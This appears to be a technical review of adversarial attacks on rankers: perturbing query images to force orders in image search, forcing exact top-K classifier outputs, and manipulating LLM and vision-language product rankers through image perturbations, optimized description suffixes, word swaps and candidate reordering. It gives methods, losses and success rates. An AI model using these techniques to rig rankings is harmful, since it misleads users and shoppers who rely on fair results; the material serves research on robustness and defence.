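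### PGD against search on the rank correlation itself

An attacker without the weights cannot run PGD directly, and a query altered using another network does not produce the chosen order. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on Fashion-MNIST, altered queries reached τ between 0.268 and 0.412 on the network used to make them, but between −0.014 and 0.020 on every other network reported. Attacks on a single item transfer better. In the 2020 experiments on MNIST, an item that PGD had raised from 50 to 2.1 percent on one network reached 31.3 percent on a larger network not used in the attack. This is probably because different networks place broadly the same pictures close together but order five near neighbours differently.

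Zhou and colleagues therefore maximised τ directly with gradient-free search, allowing 1,000 queries per image. NES and SPSA, which estimate a gradient from the metric's values at randomly changed images, did best overall. Each step used 50 random changes, so 1,000 queries allowed 20 steps. The simplest method they tried drew 1,000 random perturbations and kept the best.

The paper reports the white-box and gradient-free results separately and does not compare them. The comparison here comes from its tables and covers five items, a budget of 4/255 and a list the attacker can see in full.

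| Attack | Fashion-MNIST τ | Fashion-MNIST mean rank | SOP τ | SOP mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with the top-keeping term | 0.412 | 9.1 | 0.448 | 4.9 |
| PGD without it | 0.561 | 27.2 | 0.932 | 973.9 |
| NES | 0.416 | 3.1 | 0.283 | 15.6 |
| SPSA | 0.407 | 3.2 | 0.284 | 11.9 |
| Best of 1,000 random perturbations | 0.309 | 2.3 | 0.229 | 8.5 |

The attacks differ in more than their use of gradients. PGD computes 24 gradients, while the gradient-free methods use 1,000 lists, so neither has an obvious advantage in computation. The gradient-free methods optimize only τ, with no term for staying near the top, so PGD without that term is the closer match. PGD also returns its last image, while the random method returns the best it has found.

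On SOP, PGD clearly outperforms SPSA. With the top-keeping term, it produces a better order and leaves the items higher in the list. Without the term, its τ is more than three times as high as SPSA's. Gradient-free search works less well because the images are large. Zhou and colleagues had to restrict it to perturbations described by 32 by 32 colour pixels. Without this restriction, τ fell from 0.284 to 0.171 for SPSA and from 0.283 to 0.192 for NES.

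The result is the opposite on Fashion-MNIST. NES matches PGD's τ and leaves the items about six places higher, although its objective doesn't reward high ranks. PGD doesn't do as well as NES at any weight on the term that keeps items near the top. At a weight of 100, PGD gets a τ of 0.274 and a mean rank of 4.9, and even the best random perturbation does better on both measures.

The gap is wider for longer lists. With 25 items and a budget of 16/255, PGD without the top-keeping term reached 0.189 on Fashion-MNIST, at a mean rank of 25.3. The best of 1,000 random perturbations reached 0.218 at a mean rank of 25.8, and SPSA reached 0.363 at a mean rank of 46.4. All three attacks search the same box, so it contained images with a much better order that PGD did not find.

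### Why PGD misses better orders

Zhou and colleagues were puzzled that a larger budget pushes the chosen items further down the list on Fashion-MNIST but brings them back up on SOP. They offer a three-part explanation, which they call speculation.

An image file stores whole levels from 0 to 255, so 1/255 is treated as the smallest sensible PGD step. Fashion-MNIST embeddings of the same kind of garment lie close together, so one such step can move the query past many neighbours. The two parts of the loss also improve in turn, which makes the loss curves zigzag. On even steps the order improves while the items fall in the ranking, and on odd steps the items climb back and the order gets slightly worse. Raising the perturbation budget to 16/255 did not stop this.

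The best support for the idea that the steps are too coarse comes from another experiment in the same paper. Zhou and colleagues ran the Order Attack on networks trained to move their embeddings less when someone perturbs the image, so each step of 1/255 moves the query a shorter distance. At small budgets the attack was weaker than on the undefended network, as expected. At 16/255 on SOP it was stronger. For five items τ was 0.526 against 0.481, and the mean rank was 3.2 against 4.1. The attack also did better on both measures for 10 and 25 items. On Fashion-MNIST the results for five items were mixed. Defending the network lowered τ from 0.599 to 0.384, which is worse for the attack, but improved the mean rank from 13.4 to 3.1.

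The 1/255 step is less of a hard limit than Zhou and colleagues suggest. The finished image must use whole levels, but an attacker could change only some of the pixels, whereas a signed step changes every pixel with a non-zero gradient. On a 784-pixel image whose pixels all matter equally, changing one pixel by one level shifts a distance by 1/784 as much as a full signed step does. An attacker can also keep fractional values during the search and round at the end. Kira and colleagues used steps of a tenth of a level when they attacked with a budget of 1/255. Rounding could undo a delicate order, but the attacker can check for that.

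NES and SPSA complicate the explanation further, because they worked best with signed steps of 2/255, twice the size of PGD's. A possible reason is that their gradient estimates are noisy. If many of the signs are wrong, their effects on a distance partly cancel, so a step of the same size in pixels moves the query less in the embedding space. With random signs on 784 equally important pixels, the typical shift is 1/28 of that from a step with every sign correct. Noise may therefore give these methods the fine control that PGD lacks. This would also fit the results on SOP, where the images are much larger, random changes shift distances very little, and gradient-free search falls behind.

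The mismatch between the hinge loss and τ may also explain PGD's poor results, since PGD can lower the loss by making all the distances more similar without putting the items in the right order. This cannot be the main problem for five items on SOP, where the same loss gave τ 0.932, but it could matter for 25 crowded items on Fashion-MNIST, where PGD did worse than random perturbations. Zhou and colleagues did not vary PGD's step size, add a margin to the loss or keep the image with the best τ, so their results cannot distinguish a poor loss from poor search settings.

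Target orders that no allowed perturbation can produce explain less of the gap, because they limit every attack equally and SPSA found better orders than PGD within the same perturbation bound. They may still explain part of the shortfall shared by all methods, since no attack on Fashion-MNIST came near a τ of 1. For five items on SOP they seem to matter little, because nearly all the random target orders could be reached once the items were allowed to fall in the ranking.

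### When a larger budget makes the attack worse

Real search engines show only the top of the list. To attack them, Zhou and colleagues use a version of τ in which a pair scores +1 if it is in the wanted order and −1 if it is in the wrong order or either item is no longer shown. The penalty for losing an item is severe in short lists. Five items form ten pairs, so if one item disappears, four pairs score −1, and even if the other six are in the wanted order, the total is only (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2.

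The table gives this score for five items on SOP when the engine shows 50 results. For NES, it also gives the score when the engine shows only five results.

| Attack | Results shown | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random perturbations | 50 | 0.180 | 0.216 | 0.190 | 0.126 |
| NES | 50 | 0.247 | 0.283 | 0.246 | 0.152 |
| SPSA | 50 | 0.241 | 0.287 | 0.297 | 0.303 |
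| NES | 5 | 0.185 | 0.139 | 0.076 | 0.030 |

A larger budget cannot make the best available image worse, because the larger box contains the smaller one, so the decline is a failure of the search. A perturbation drawn from a larger box moves the query farther on average. Once all five items are out of view, every nearby image also scores −1, so the scores provide no information for estimating a gradient. A random start is harmful for the same reason.

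SPSA avoids the decline when 50 results are visible, and its settings may explain why. Zhou and colleagues scaled the NES noise with the budget, so at 16/255 most NES samples lie far from the current image. They kept SPSA samples 2/255 away at every budget, so more of them stayed in the region where the items are visible. They do not discuss this difference.

White-box attacks can have the same problem. In the 2021 extension, Zhou and colleagues replaced the fixed weight on the top-keeping term with one that grows exponentially as the protected items fall in the ranking. On a dataset of car photographs, altering the query with a budget of 2/255 moved a chosen item from about 0.5 percent of the way down the ranking to 10.0 percent, but a budget of 8/255 moved it only to 3.8 percent. With the larger budget, early steps changed the query enough to trigger a huge penalty, and PGD used its remaining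 steps to move the protected items back up. Without the term, a budget of 8/255 moved the item down to 99.6 percent.

On JD's live service, which shows 50 results, random perturbations of 16/255 made almost all of the five chosen items disappear. At 4/255, between one and three of the five usually remained. At 2/255, nearly all of them did, but their order changed considerably. At 1/255, the top item seldom moved and the others shifted slightly. Zhou and colleagues chose 1/255 for an attack meant to keep the top item in place and reverse the other four, which SPSA achieved in 200 queries. The reversal required changing the scores of those four by less than 0.07, while the top item scored about 0.7.

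Longer lists were also much harder to attack on live services. With 100 queries per image and the same budget of 1/255, the average score on JD was 0.187 for ten items and 0.039 for 25. Changes that small had little effect on Bing image search, possibly because it processes images differently before embedding them. With a budget of 8/255, the average score on Bing was 0.452 for five items, 0.152 for ten and 0.001 for 25.

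## Forcing an exact top-K order with constraints

A classifier also produces a ranking, because its logits put every class in order. In an ordered top-K attack, the attacker picks K wrong classes t₁, …, t_K and tries to make them the K highest-scoring classes, in that order:

z(t₁) > z(t₂) > … > z(t_K) > z(j), for every class j outside the list.

The order of classes below the top K doesn't matter. With K = 1, the attack is the ordinary targeted attack, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow 999 possible targets per image. With K = 5, there are about 10¹⁵ possible ordered lists.

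Two related attacks have looser goals than an exact top-K order. *GSBA^K* (2025) describes an unordered attack, which places K chosen classes in the top K in any order. *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) only pushes the true class out of the top k, without choosing what replaces it.

An attacker might care about the order because an attack is harder to notice if it produces a plausible list. *QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) gives the example of a tool that sorts mammograms into seven risk levels. An attacker who wants to delay treatment could make the top three "moderate, low, minimal", which looks like a normal result for a low-risk patient, whereas a jumbled list might prompt someone to check.

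### Two penalty losses

Zhang and Wu (2019) introduced the ordered attack in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, after noticing that ordinary targeted attacks barely lower the true class's rank. The strongest version of the Carlini–Wagner attack they ran fooled ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on every test image, but left the true class in the top five on 87 percent of them.

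The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed budget. It minimises the Euclidean size of the change plus a penalty for missing the goal, and it tries several weights for the penalty. Zhang and Wu extended the penalty to a list:

loss = Σ max(0, (highest logit outside t₁, …, tᵢ) − z(tᵢ)), summing over i = 1, …, K.

This is a relative of the pairwise hinge losses for rankers. It is zero exactly when the order is right or tied.

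In their second loss, adversarial distillation, the attacker chooses a target probability distribution with the wanted order and minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between it and the model's output. Zhang and Wu gave the first target a logit of 10, each later target 0.3 less, and all other classes logits near zero. For K = 5, the targets then get roughly 33, 24, 18, 13 and 10 percent of the probability.

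For random lists of five classes on ResNet-50, nine runs of 30 steps succeeded 29.3 percent of the time with the hinge loss and 80.7 percent with distillation. With 1,000 steps per run, both succeeded every time, and distillation needed a smaller change (a Euclidean norm of 1.35 against 2.16).

Paniagua and colleagues explain why the search is slow using an example with five classes and the target list 2, 3, 1. Suppose the network currently ranks the classes 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The three targets are already in the right relative order, and only classes 4 and 5 are out of place. The hinge loss is z₄ − z₂ + z₄ − z₃ + z₄ − z₁, so its gradient pushes classes 1, 2 and 3 up equally, and no term keeps them in order. The next step may produce 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. The loss then penalises the new mistakes, so the search can recover, but it needs extra steps to restore an order it already had. A longer target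 list has more pairs whose order can be disturbed in this way.

Distillation has a different problem because it sets a target probability for every class, including those whose order is irrelevant. A correct order therefore still has a positive loss if the probabilities differ from the chosen values. The loss also weights mistakes unevenly, even though the attack has to get every pair of targets in the right order. With Zhang and Wu's spacing and K = 20, suppose the network matches the target distribution except that two neighbouring targets are swapped. The loss is about 220 times as large for a swap of the first two targets as for a swap of the last two, because the last targets have so little probability.

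### The order as four inequalities

QuadAttacK replaces the penalty with a set of constraints that specify the order. For the list 2, 3, 1, four inequalities are enough, and each is one row of a matrix D that multiplies the logits.

| Requirement | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₂ − z₃ > 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| z₃ − z₁ > 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| z₁ − z₄ > 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
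| z₁ − z₅ > 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The other comparisons follow from these. For example, class 2 outranks class 4 because it outranks 3, which outranks 1, which outranks 4. With C classes there are C − 1 rows, whatever K is, so ImageNet needs 999.

The method relies on the last layer of most classifiers being linear. The earlier layers turn the image into a feature vector h, and the logits are z = Wh + b, where W and b are fixed weights. The inequalities are therefore linear in h as well, and the attacker can look for the nearest feature vector that satisfies them:

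minimise |h* − h|² over h*, subject to D(Wh* + b) ≥ 0.2 in every row.

The margin of 0.2 keeps the solution off the boundary, where logits tie. The problem is a quadratic program because it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. If any point satisfies the constraints, exactly one is nearest, and standard solvers find it.

A small example shows how constraints differ from a penalty. Suppose the features are the logits themselves, with values 1, 4, 3, 5 and 2 for classes 1 to 5, which gives the ranking 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The nearest values that satisfy the constraints are 3.0, 4, 3.2, 2.8 and 2. Class 1 rises by 2, class 4 falls by 2.2, and class 3 rises by 0.2 to keep its margin over class 1. Classes 2 and 5 do not change. The hinge gradient would first raise classes 1, 2 and 3 by the same amount.

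When only one inequality matters, as when a single target has to overtake the true class, the program's solution is to move along the difference between the two classes' weights until the gap closes. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) uses this formula against classifiers whose linear last layer takes a list of concept scores as input. For several classes, it offers the matrix pseudoinverse as a shortcut, which treats every inequality as an equation and so usually moves farther than necessary. In the five-class case, the pseudoinverse would shift classes 2 and 5 too.

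### Moving the image

The program gives a feature vector, but the attacker needs an image. QuadAttacK therefore alternates between two operations.

1. It computes the features of the current image and solves the program for h*.
2. It takes one gradient step on the pixels to reduce λ|h* − h| + |δ|, where δ is the change to the image and λ is a weight, and clips the result to valid pixel values.

It then solves the program again from the new features. The second term in the loss keeps the change small. The method has no fixed perturbation budget to project onto, so it is not PGD in the usual sense.

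Only the first operation is exact. The second depends on gradients through the whole network, so it can stall or stop at a poor local solution like any other attack. There may also be no input that produces the target h*. For example, ResNet-50's features can't be negative because they are averages of non-negative outputs, but the program doesn't require h* to be non-negative. If no feature vector gives the chosen order, as with the impossible orders in image search, the program has no solution.

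Paniagua and colleagues tested four ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two vision transformers (ViT-B and DeiT-S), on 1,000 images that all four classify correctly. They gave each image five random target lists for each K. The table gives the average success rate. The attacks had nine runs of 30 steps for K = 5 and one run of 60 steps for larger K.

| Network | K = 5, hinge | K = 5, distillation | K = 5, QuadAttacK | K = 10, hinge | K = 10, distillation | K = 10, QuadAttacK | K = 20, QuadAttacK |
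|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 42.2% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 0% | 10.0% | 99.8% | 25.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.7% | 96.9% | 99.3% | 13.9% | 51.1% | 99.6% | 91.8% |
| ViT-B | 10.7% | 45.8% | 75.3% | 0% | 0% | 84.8% | 59.6% |
| DEiT-S | 22.0% | 72.7% | 95.3% | 0% | 5.3% | 97.8% | 75.0% |

At K = 20, both penalty losses failed on every image. At K = 1, the three methods performed about equally, which makes sense because there is no order to preserve.

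QuadAttacK also made somewhat smaller changes at K = 5, with an average Euclidean size of 1.61 on ResNet-50, compared with 1.93 for distillation and 3.35 for the hinge loss. At K = 10 its average was only slightly smaller than distillation's, 5.06 compared with 5.21, although these averages cover only successful attacks and distillation succeeded on far fewer images.

Comparing attacks by step count favors QuadAttacK, because each of its steps includes a quadratic program. On ResNet-50, QuadAttacK ran 2.47 steps a second and distillation ran 32.02, so 60 QuadAttacK steps take about as long as 780 distillation steps. Extra time doesn't seem to close the gap in success rate, though. Nine distillation runs of 60 steps, 540 in all, raised its success rate at K = 10 only from 10.0 to 20.2 percent. But Paniagua and colleagues did not try a single long run at K = 10, and long runs were what made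 the penalties effective at K = 5.

### Solving for the pixels directly

Two years later, Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, pointed out that the nearest feature vector need not correspond to the smallest change in the image. Their attack, RisingAttacK, writes the inequalities in terms of the pixels. At each step, it uses the gradient of each logit to approximate the network as linear around the current image, then moves to the nearest image that satisfies the inequalities under that approximation. Tursynbek and colleagues had used a similar approximation in their untargeted attack.

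Computing a thousand logit gradients of 150,528 values each at every step would take too long, so RisingAttacK keeps only the K targets, the 5K highest-scoring other classes and one smooth maximum over the rest. For K = 20 that leaves 120 inequalities, and the smallest change that satisfies them is a combination of at most 120 directions in pixel space.

The written derivation makes a mistake when it rotates both sides of the inequalities to simplify them, because a rotation doesn't preserve inequalities between lists of numbers. Multiplying by −1, the simplest case, reverses them. The simplified program therefore isn't equivalent to the original, and its solution may not be the nearest image. The reported success rates don't depend on the derivation, since they come from the network's output on the finished images.

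The table compares the two attacks at K = 20 with 60 steps. It reports the largest pixel change in levels out of 255, averaged over successful attacks. DEiT-B is a larger version of DEiT-S.

| Network | QuadAttacK, success | RisingAttacK, success | QuadAttacK, Euclidean size | RisingAttacK, Euclidean size | QuadAttacK, largest pixel change | RisingAttacK, largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
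| ResNet-50 | 83.4% | 83.1% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 7.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 83.4% | 98.1% | 11.6 | 6.0 | 32.3 | 11.9 |
| ViT-B | 78.3% | 98.6% | 7.9 | 3.8 | 20.8 | 9.2 |
| DEiT-B | 96.1% | 99.6% | 7.7 | 2.9 | 18.7 | 7.2 |

RisingAttacK makes much smaller changes and still works at K = 30 on all four networks, with success rates from 40.7 to 95.3 percent. On ViT-B at K = 5, however, it succeeded on 57.1 percent of attempts, compared with 99.8 percent for QuadAttacK. The paper's combined score, which multiplies the ratio of success rates by the average ratio of change sizes, is still better for RisingAttacK there because its changes are smaller. RisingAttacK is also slower for long lists, taking 43 seconds per image on ViT-B at K = 30, compared with 5 for QuadAttacK.

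QuadAttacK's success rate on ResNet-50 at K = 20 with 60 steps was 25.5 percent in the 2023 study and 83.4 percent in the 2025 study. The later study used different pretrained weights and started from the unaltered image instead of a noisy one, and its successful changes were larger (10.1, up from 7.7). Without a fixed limit on the size of the change, a success rate is not very informative by itself, because an attacker can often raise it by making larger changes.

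### What a Euclidean attack implies for the box

All these attacks minimise the Euclidean size of the perturbation, which does not translate directly into an L-infinity budget. In a 224 by 224 colour image, changing every value by 8 levels out of 255 gives a Euclidean size of about 12.2. QuadAttacK's perturbations at K = 20 on ResNet-50 averaged 7.7 in 2023. Spread evenly, that would be about 5 levels per value, but the largest pixel change averaged 24 levels, three times the usual budget of 8.

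When a QuadAttacK result falls outside the box, the box may still contain an image with the chosen order, and a search that spread the change over more pixels might find it. RisingAttacK's largest pixel change averages 7.2 levels on ResNet-50 and DEiT-B, so an exact top-20 order exists within 8/255 for at least some images. RisingAttacK keeps the changes this small partly by trimming the largest 0.5% of them after each solve, while the program itself places no limit on the pixels.

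An attack could put the L-infinity limit into the pixel program instead. With one linear inequality, the solution is the usual sign step, as in the L-infinity version of Tursynbek and colleagues' attack. With several, it is a sign step along a weighted sum of their gradients, and the attacker has to solve for the weights. Neither QuadAttacK nor RisingAttacK does this, and neither study runs PGD on an ordered list inside a fixed box, so they don't show how much of the penalties' failure at large K would carry over to that setting.

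The constraint approach would also fit image search. One item ranks above another when the query's embedding lies on its side of the plane halfway between them, so a wanted order becomes a set of linear inequalities on that embedding. A quadratic program could find the nearest embedding that satisfies them, and one more constraint for each other catalogue item could keep the chosen items at the top. The attacker would still have to change the photograph by gradient steps until its embedding reached that point, which could remain the harder part on crowded catalogues such as Fashion-MNIST.

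## Rankers that read and write a whole list

In listwise ranking, a language model reads the request and the descriptions of all the candidates in one prompt, then lists the candidates from most to least recommended without giving each a separate score. A vision-language model can do the same with a photograph of each candidate. Since the model reads all the items together, altering one photograph can also change the order of the others.

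With no scores or distances to work on, the attacker has to raise the probability that the model writes a chosen list.

### The probability of a written list

At each position in its answer, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. Under greedy decoding, it writes the most probable token.

To use these probabilities, the attacker chooses a target text r₁, r₂, …, r_N, feeds it to the model as if the model had already written it, and adds up the loss for each token:

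loss = −Σ log p(rₙ | prompt, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁), summing over n = 1, …, N.

This loss is the classifier's cross-entropy, computed once per token with the whole vocabulary as the classes. One backward pass gives its gradient with respect to an image's pixels, and PGD then proceeds as usual. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) describes the standard attack of this kind as PGD from the original image with a fixed budget ε. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that imperceptible image changes can control each token that a vision-language model writes.

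As with the softmax loss on a list of scores, a summed loss below log 2 guarantees that greedy decoding writes exactly the target text. Above that threshold there is no guarantee, and the average loss per token can be misleading. Suppose the target has 50 tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 1 percent and each of the others 99 percent. The average loss is only 0.10, but the model starts with a different token, and the other 49 probabilities apply only to text that starts with the target's first token.

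The loss can also be stricter than the attacker needs. A seller who wants one product at the top of a list of ten doesn't care how the other nine are ordered, so any of 362,880 orders would do. If the target text spells out the whole list, the loss rewards only one of those orders, in one particular wording.

### Product ranking with Qwen2.5-VL

Du, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization*, used this loss against Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight vision-language model. They collected Amazon listings in ten product categories and gave the model ten products at a time, each with a photograph, a name and a description. They targeted each product in turn, and the attacker could change only that product's listing.

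The image attack raises the probability of a ranking that puts the target first. The text attack adds a suffix to the description, following StealthRank, an earlier method for text-only rankers. The attack represents the suffix as continuous token scores, optimises them by gradient, and converts them into words at the end. Penalties keep the suffix fluent and discourage obvious words such as "top". The joint attack alternates between improving the suffix with the image fixed and improving the image with the suffix fixed. For comparison, Du and colleagues also asked commercial models to improve the description and the photograph, as an ordinary seller might.

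| Change to the listing | Average places gained | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.73 | 16% |
| Image only | 1.30 | 29% |
| Text and image | 2.25 | 50% |
| Rewriting by commercial models | 0.30 | 7% |

The maximum average gain is 4.5 places, because the ten targets start 0 to 9 places below the top and a perfect attack would raise each one to first place. A random reshuffle would gain nothing on average, although Du and colleagues describe 4.5 as the expected change under random promotion.

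Du and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of change reinforce each other, since the joint gain of 2.25 exceeds the sum of the separate gains, 2.03. Their results by category give much weaker support. The joint gain was larger than the sum in four categories, equal to it in two and smaller in four. On desk lamps, the text attack alone gained 2.2 places and the joint attack 1.4.

The joint attack's surplus over the sum of the separate gains comes entirely from baby strollers, where it gained 3.9 places against a sum of 1.7. In the other nine categories together, the joint gain exactly equals the sum of the separate gains, at 2.07 places. Each category has only ten targets, so one product jumping from last place to first moves the category's average by 0.9. Changing both text and image usually does better than changing only one, but the data don't establish any synergy.

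Du and colleagues assume that a real seller would optimise against an open model and hope the result transfers to the unknown one, but they tested the attack only on the model it was optimised for. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, found that image changes computed on public CLIP models, which match pictures with captions, transfer reliably to commercial vision-language models and can influence product recommendations. Those attacks change how the model interprets the picture, which probably transfers more easily than a change in the probability of one exact sentence.

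### A penalty in place of a budget

Du and colleagues call their image attack PGD, and it does take signed gradient steps. But the only limit they impose is that pixels stay within the valid range. They give no ε, and their update has no projection onto a box around the original photograph. To keep the change inconspicuous, they add two penalties to the loss:

total loss = target loss + λₛ · smoothness + λₘ · magnitude.

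The smoothness term sums the squared differences between the changes to neighbouring pixels. The magnitude term sums the absolute changes to all pixels, with a larger weight on the product than on the background.

A magnitude penalty affects a signed attack differently from a hard limit. Suppose the attacker's gain per unit of change is again the three-pixel gradient (0.5, −0.1, 0.02), and the penalty subtracts 0.3 per unit of change in each pixel. The first pixel moves by α at every step as long as its gain stays above the penalty. The gains from the other two are smaller than the penalty, so each moves away from its original value and then back. Under an L-infinity budget, all three pixels would move to the edge of the box and stop there.

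The penalty thus mainly determines which pixels change, while the number and size of the steps determine by how much. The smoothness term discourages isolated spikes but does not penalize shifting a whole region by the same amount. Du and colleagues do not report the step size, the number of steps or the largest resulting pixel change, so readers cannot plot their result on a curve of attack strength against ε. Their gain of 1.30 places may come from changes smaller than 8/255 or from much larger ones.

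The missing budget also affects comparisons within the study. The joint attack updates the image over several rounds, and without a fixed limit it may change the image more than the image-only attack does, which could explain some of its advantage. Du and colleagues then varied the two weights, and setting both to 5 reproduces the joint attack's result of 2.25.

| Penalties in the loss | Average places gained |
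|---|---|
| Smoothness and magnitude, both with weight 10 | 1.53 |
| Smoothness and magnitude, both with weight 5 | 2.25 |
| Magnitude only, with weight 5 | 2.31 |
| Smoothness only, with weight 5 | 2.72 |
| Neither | 2.29 |

Doubling both weights cuts the gain by about a third. Removing the magnitude penalty gives the strongest attack but visibly distorts the photographs. In one failure case, the attack raised a product from last place to first but left artefacts that anyone would notice. Du and colleagues say such cases break their rule that the change must be hard to see. Under a hard budget, they would have counted as failures at a stated ε.

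The last row is odd, because removing both penalties should let the attack do at least as well as it does with either one. Du and colleagues suspect that the image overfits to a target text that begins "1." followed by the product's name. The model may instead begin its answer with an introductory sentence, and then the attack fails. The 50-token example illustrates the same gap in the surrogate loss, although Du and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

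The sample output for a list of mops fits the explanation. The model opened with a sentence introducing its ranking both before and after the attack, and the target mop rose from ninth place to fourth instead of first. An evaluator could test the explanation by including the model's usual opening in the target text. Keeping the image that gives the best actual rank would also help, as it does with a hinge-loss surrogate.

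### Gains that depend on the prompt

The probability that the ranker writes a given list depends on the entire prompt, including parts unrelated to the products, so an attack optimised under one prompt may lose most of its gain under another.

In *GEO-Bench*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this for text rankers. They compared 15 ways of editing a product's description, using 729 targets, one ranking prompt and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the main ranker. They shuffled every list into ten random orders and took the target's median rank. Their measure, normalised rank gain, divides the places gained by one less than the length of the list, so moving from last place to first scores 1. On the same scale, the image-only gain of 1.30 places in a list of ten is about 0.14.

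StealthRank's suffixes averaged a gain of 0.25 under the method's own evaluation script and 0.05 under the shared one, with the texts unchanged. The two scripts differ in chat format, product list layout, query wording and shuffling. Nimase and colleagues did not vary these one at a time, so the cause of the drop is unknown. Du and colleagues describe no shuffling and use a single prompt, so their gains may also shrink under a different script.

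The benchmark ran three gradient attacks on the ranker's own weights, but each attack used its own prompt during optimisation. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of them, a two-stage token search. Under the benchmark's prompt, the three attacks gained only 0.013 to 0.031. The six best styles of rewriting, applied by a language model with no access to the ranker, gained 0.079 to 0.125. A tree search that proposes suffixes and keeps those the ranker places highest gained 0.179, the most of any method. It used an average of 74 ranker outputs per target and less computing time than two of the gradient attacks.

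Only the tree search had access to the deployed prompt, so this result does not show that gradients are useless on text. A fair test would optimise a gradient attack on that same prompt, which Nimase and colleagues did not do.

The gradient suffixes were also the easiest to detect, because they make a description less predictable to a language model. Nimase and colleagues had another language model judge whether each description was trying to influence the ranking. They set the threshold so that it flagged 6 percent of unaltered descriptions. After this filter, the gradient suffixes kept none of their gain, while the tree search kept 0.136 of its 0.177 gain when a different model wrote its suffixes.

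### Swapping words and perturbing embeddings

PGD cannot take a small step from one word to another, but gradients can still suggest which word to swap in. A language model represents each token by an embedding e. If g is the gradient of a text's score with respect to that embedding, then replacing the token by another with embedding e′ should change the score by about

g · (e′ − e).

The attacker can evaluate this formula for the whole vocabulary at once. It is the same linear approximation that FGSM uses, but the step can't be small because it must cover the whole distance between two words. The approximation is often wrong, so attacks use it only to choose candidates, which they then run through the real model.

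*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compares this method, called HotFlip, with two that need no gradient. One uses a separate language model to propose words that fit the context. The other makes simple edits, such as inserting characters or repeating words.

They attacked a retriever, which finds candidate passages in a large collection; a reranker, which reorders those passages; and a reward model, which scores chatbot answers during training. All three score each text separately and don't write out a list, so the attack doesn't have to differentiate through one, and the main obstacle is that the input is discrete. An attack on the retriever or reranker succeeds when an irrelevant passage ranks first, and an attack on the reward model succeeds when a rejected answer outscores the preferred one. Each attack could take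 up to 512 steps and test 256 candidates per step.

The table gives the success rate on models without adversarial training, with the average number of steps in brackets. Failed attacks count as 512 steps.

| Model | Gradient-guided swaps | Context-based swaps | Simple edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 100% (16) | 100% (34) | 99.7% (63) |
| Reranker | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) | 94.2% (122) |
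| Reward model | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 93.3% (98) |

Using the gradient reduces the number of steps needed on the retriever and the reranker, but on the reward model, context-based swaps need about half as many steps as the gradient method. Every method nearly always succeeds with this much search, so the number of steps is more informative than the success rate.

In this study, Tamber and colleagues use PGD to train the model, not to attack it at test time. They start from a random point in a Euclidean ball around the token embeddings, take one projected gradient step that raises the training loss, and train the model on both the clean and the perturbed text. The perturbed embeddings are a smooth stand-in for real edits during training. They don't correspond to any words, so an attacker who has to submit text could not use them directly. The next table gives the average number of steps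 that gradient-guided swaps needed after medium-strength training of each kind. The combined method also trains on simple edits and on texts with inserted sentences or queries.

| Model | No adversarial training | PGD on embeddings | Training on HotFlip swaps | Combined training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 16.2 | 17.4 | 18.4 | 24.2 |
| Reranker | 61.8 | 76.2 | 178 | 151 |
| Reward model | 93.8 | 123 | 258 | 272 |

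Training on perturbed embeddings helps a little, while training on real word swaps helps the reranker and the reward model much more, possibly because a single small step in embedding space doesn't resemble the large jump from one word to another. The study also used only one PGD step, and more steps might do better. PGD training improved ordinary ranking quality, averaged over standard search benchmarks, from 57.0 to 58.1 for the retriever and from 61.5 to 62.2 for the reranker.

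Tamber and colleagues also repeated one comparison with a much weaker search of 128 steps and 64 candidates per step. The trained retriever looked far more robust relative to the untrained one than under the full search. Running PGD for too few iterations similarly makes image classifiers look more robust than they are.

### Changing only the order of the candidates

An attacker may be able to promote an item without editing it, by changing the order in which a listwise ranker receives its candidates. That order often affects the ranking, though it shouldn't. The attacker can't use a gradient to find a better order, because an order can't change by a small amount. Trying every order is also impractical, since 25 candidates have about 1.6 × 10²⁵ possible orders.

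*Ranked by Position* (Zhang, Cheng and Chen, 2026) studies recommenders that rank 25 films or products for a user. These rankers read the whole list in one prompt but don't write out a new list. They score each candidate by the average log-probability of its own text within the prompt, then sort the candidates by score. Most of these models read from left to right, so a candidate's score can depend on the candidates before it but not on those after it.

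The attacker controls only the input order, tries up to 50 random orders, and keeps the one that ranks the target highest. The targets are items with which the user has no recorded positive interaction. The main measure, promo@5, is the share of all targets that rank outside the top five on average over the 50 orders but inside it in at least one order tried.

With Llama-3.2-3B on film data, promo@5 was 12.0 percent, and the targets' best rank was 3.34 places better than their average rank. A single random order gave 2.3 percent, so most of the effect comes from repeated tries. On books, promo@5 reached 57 percent for the most vulnerable model. Larger models were not consistently safer. Because the search is random, these figures are lower bounds on what a cleverer attacker could achieve.

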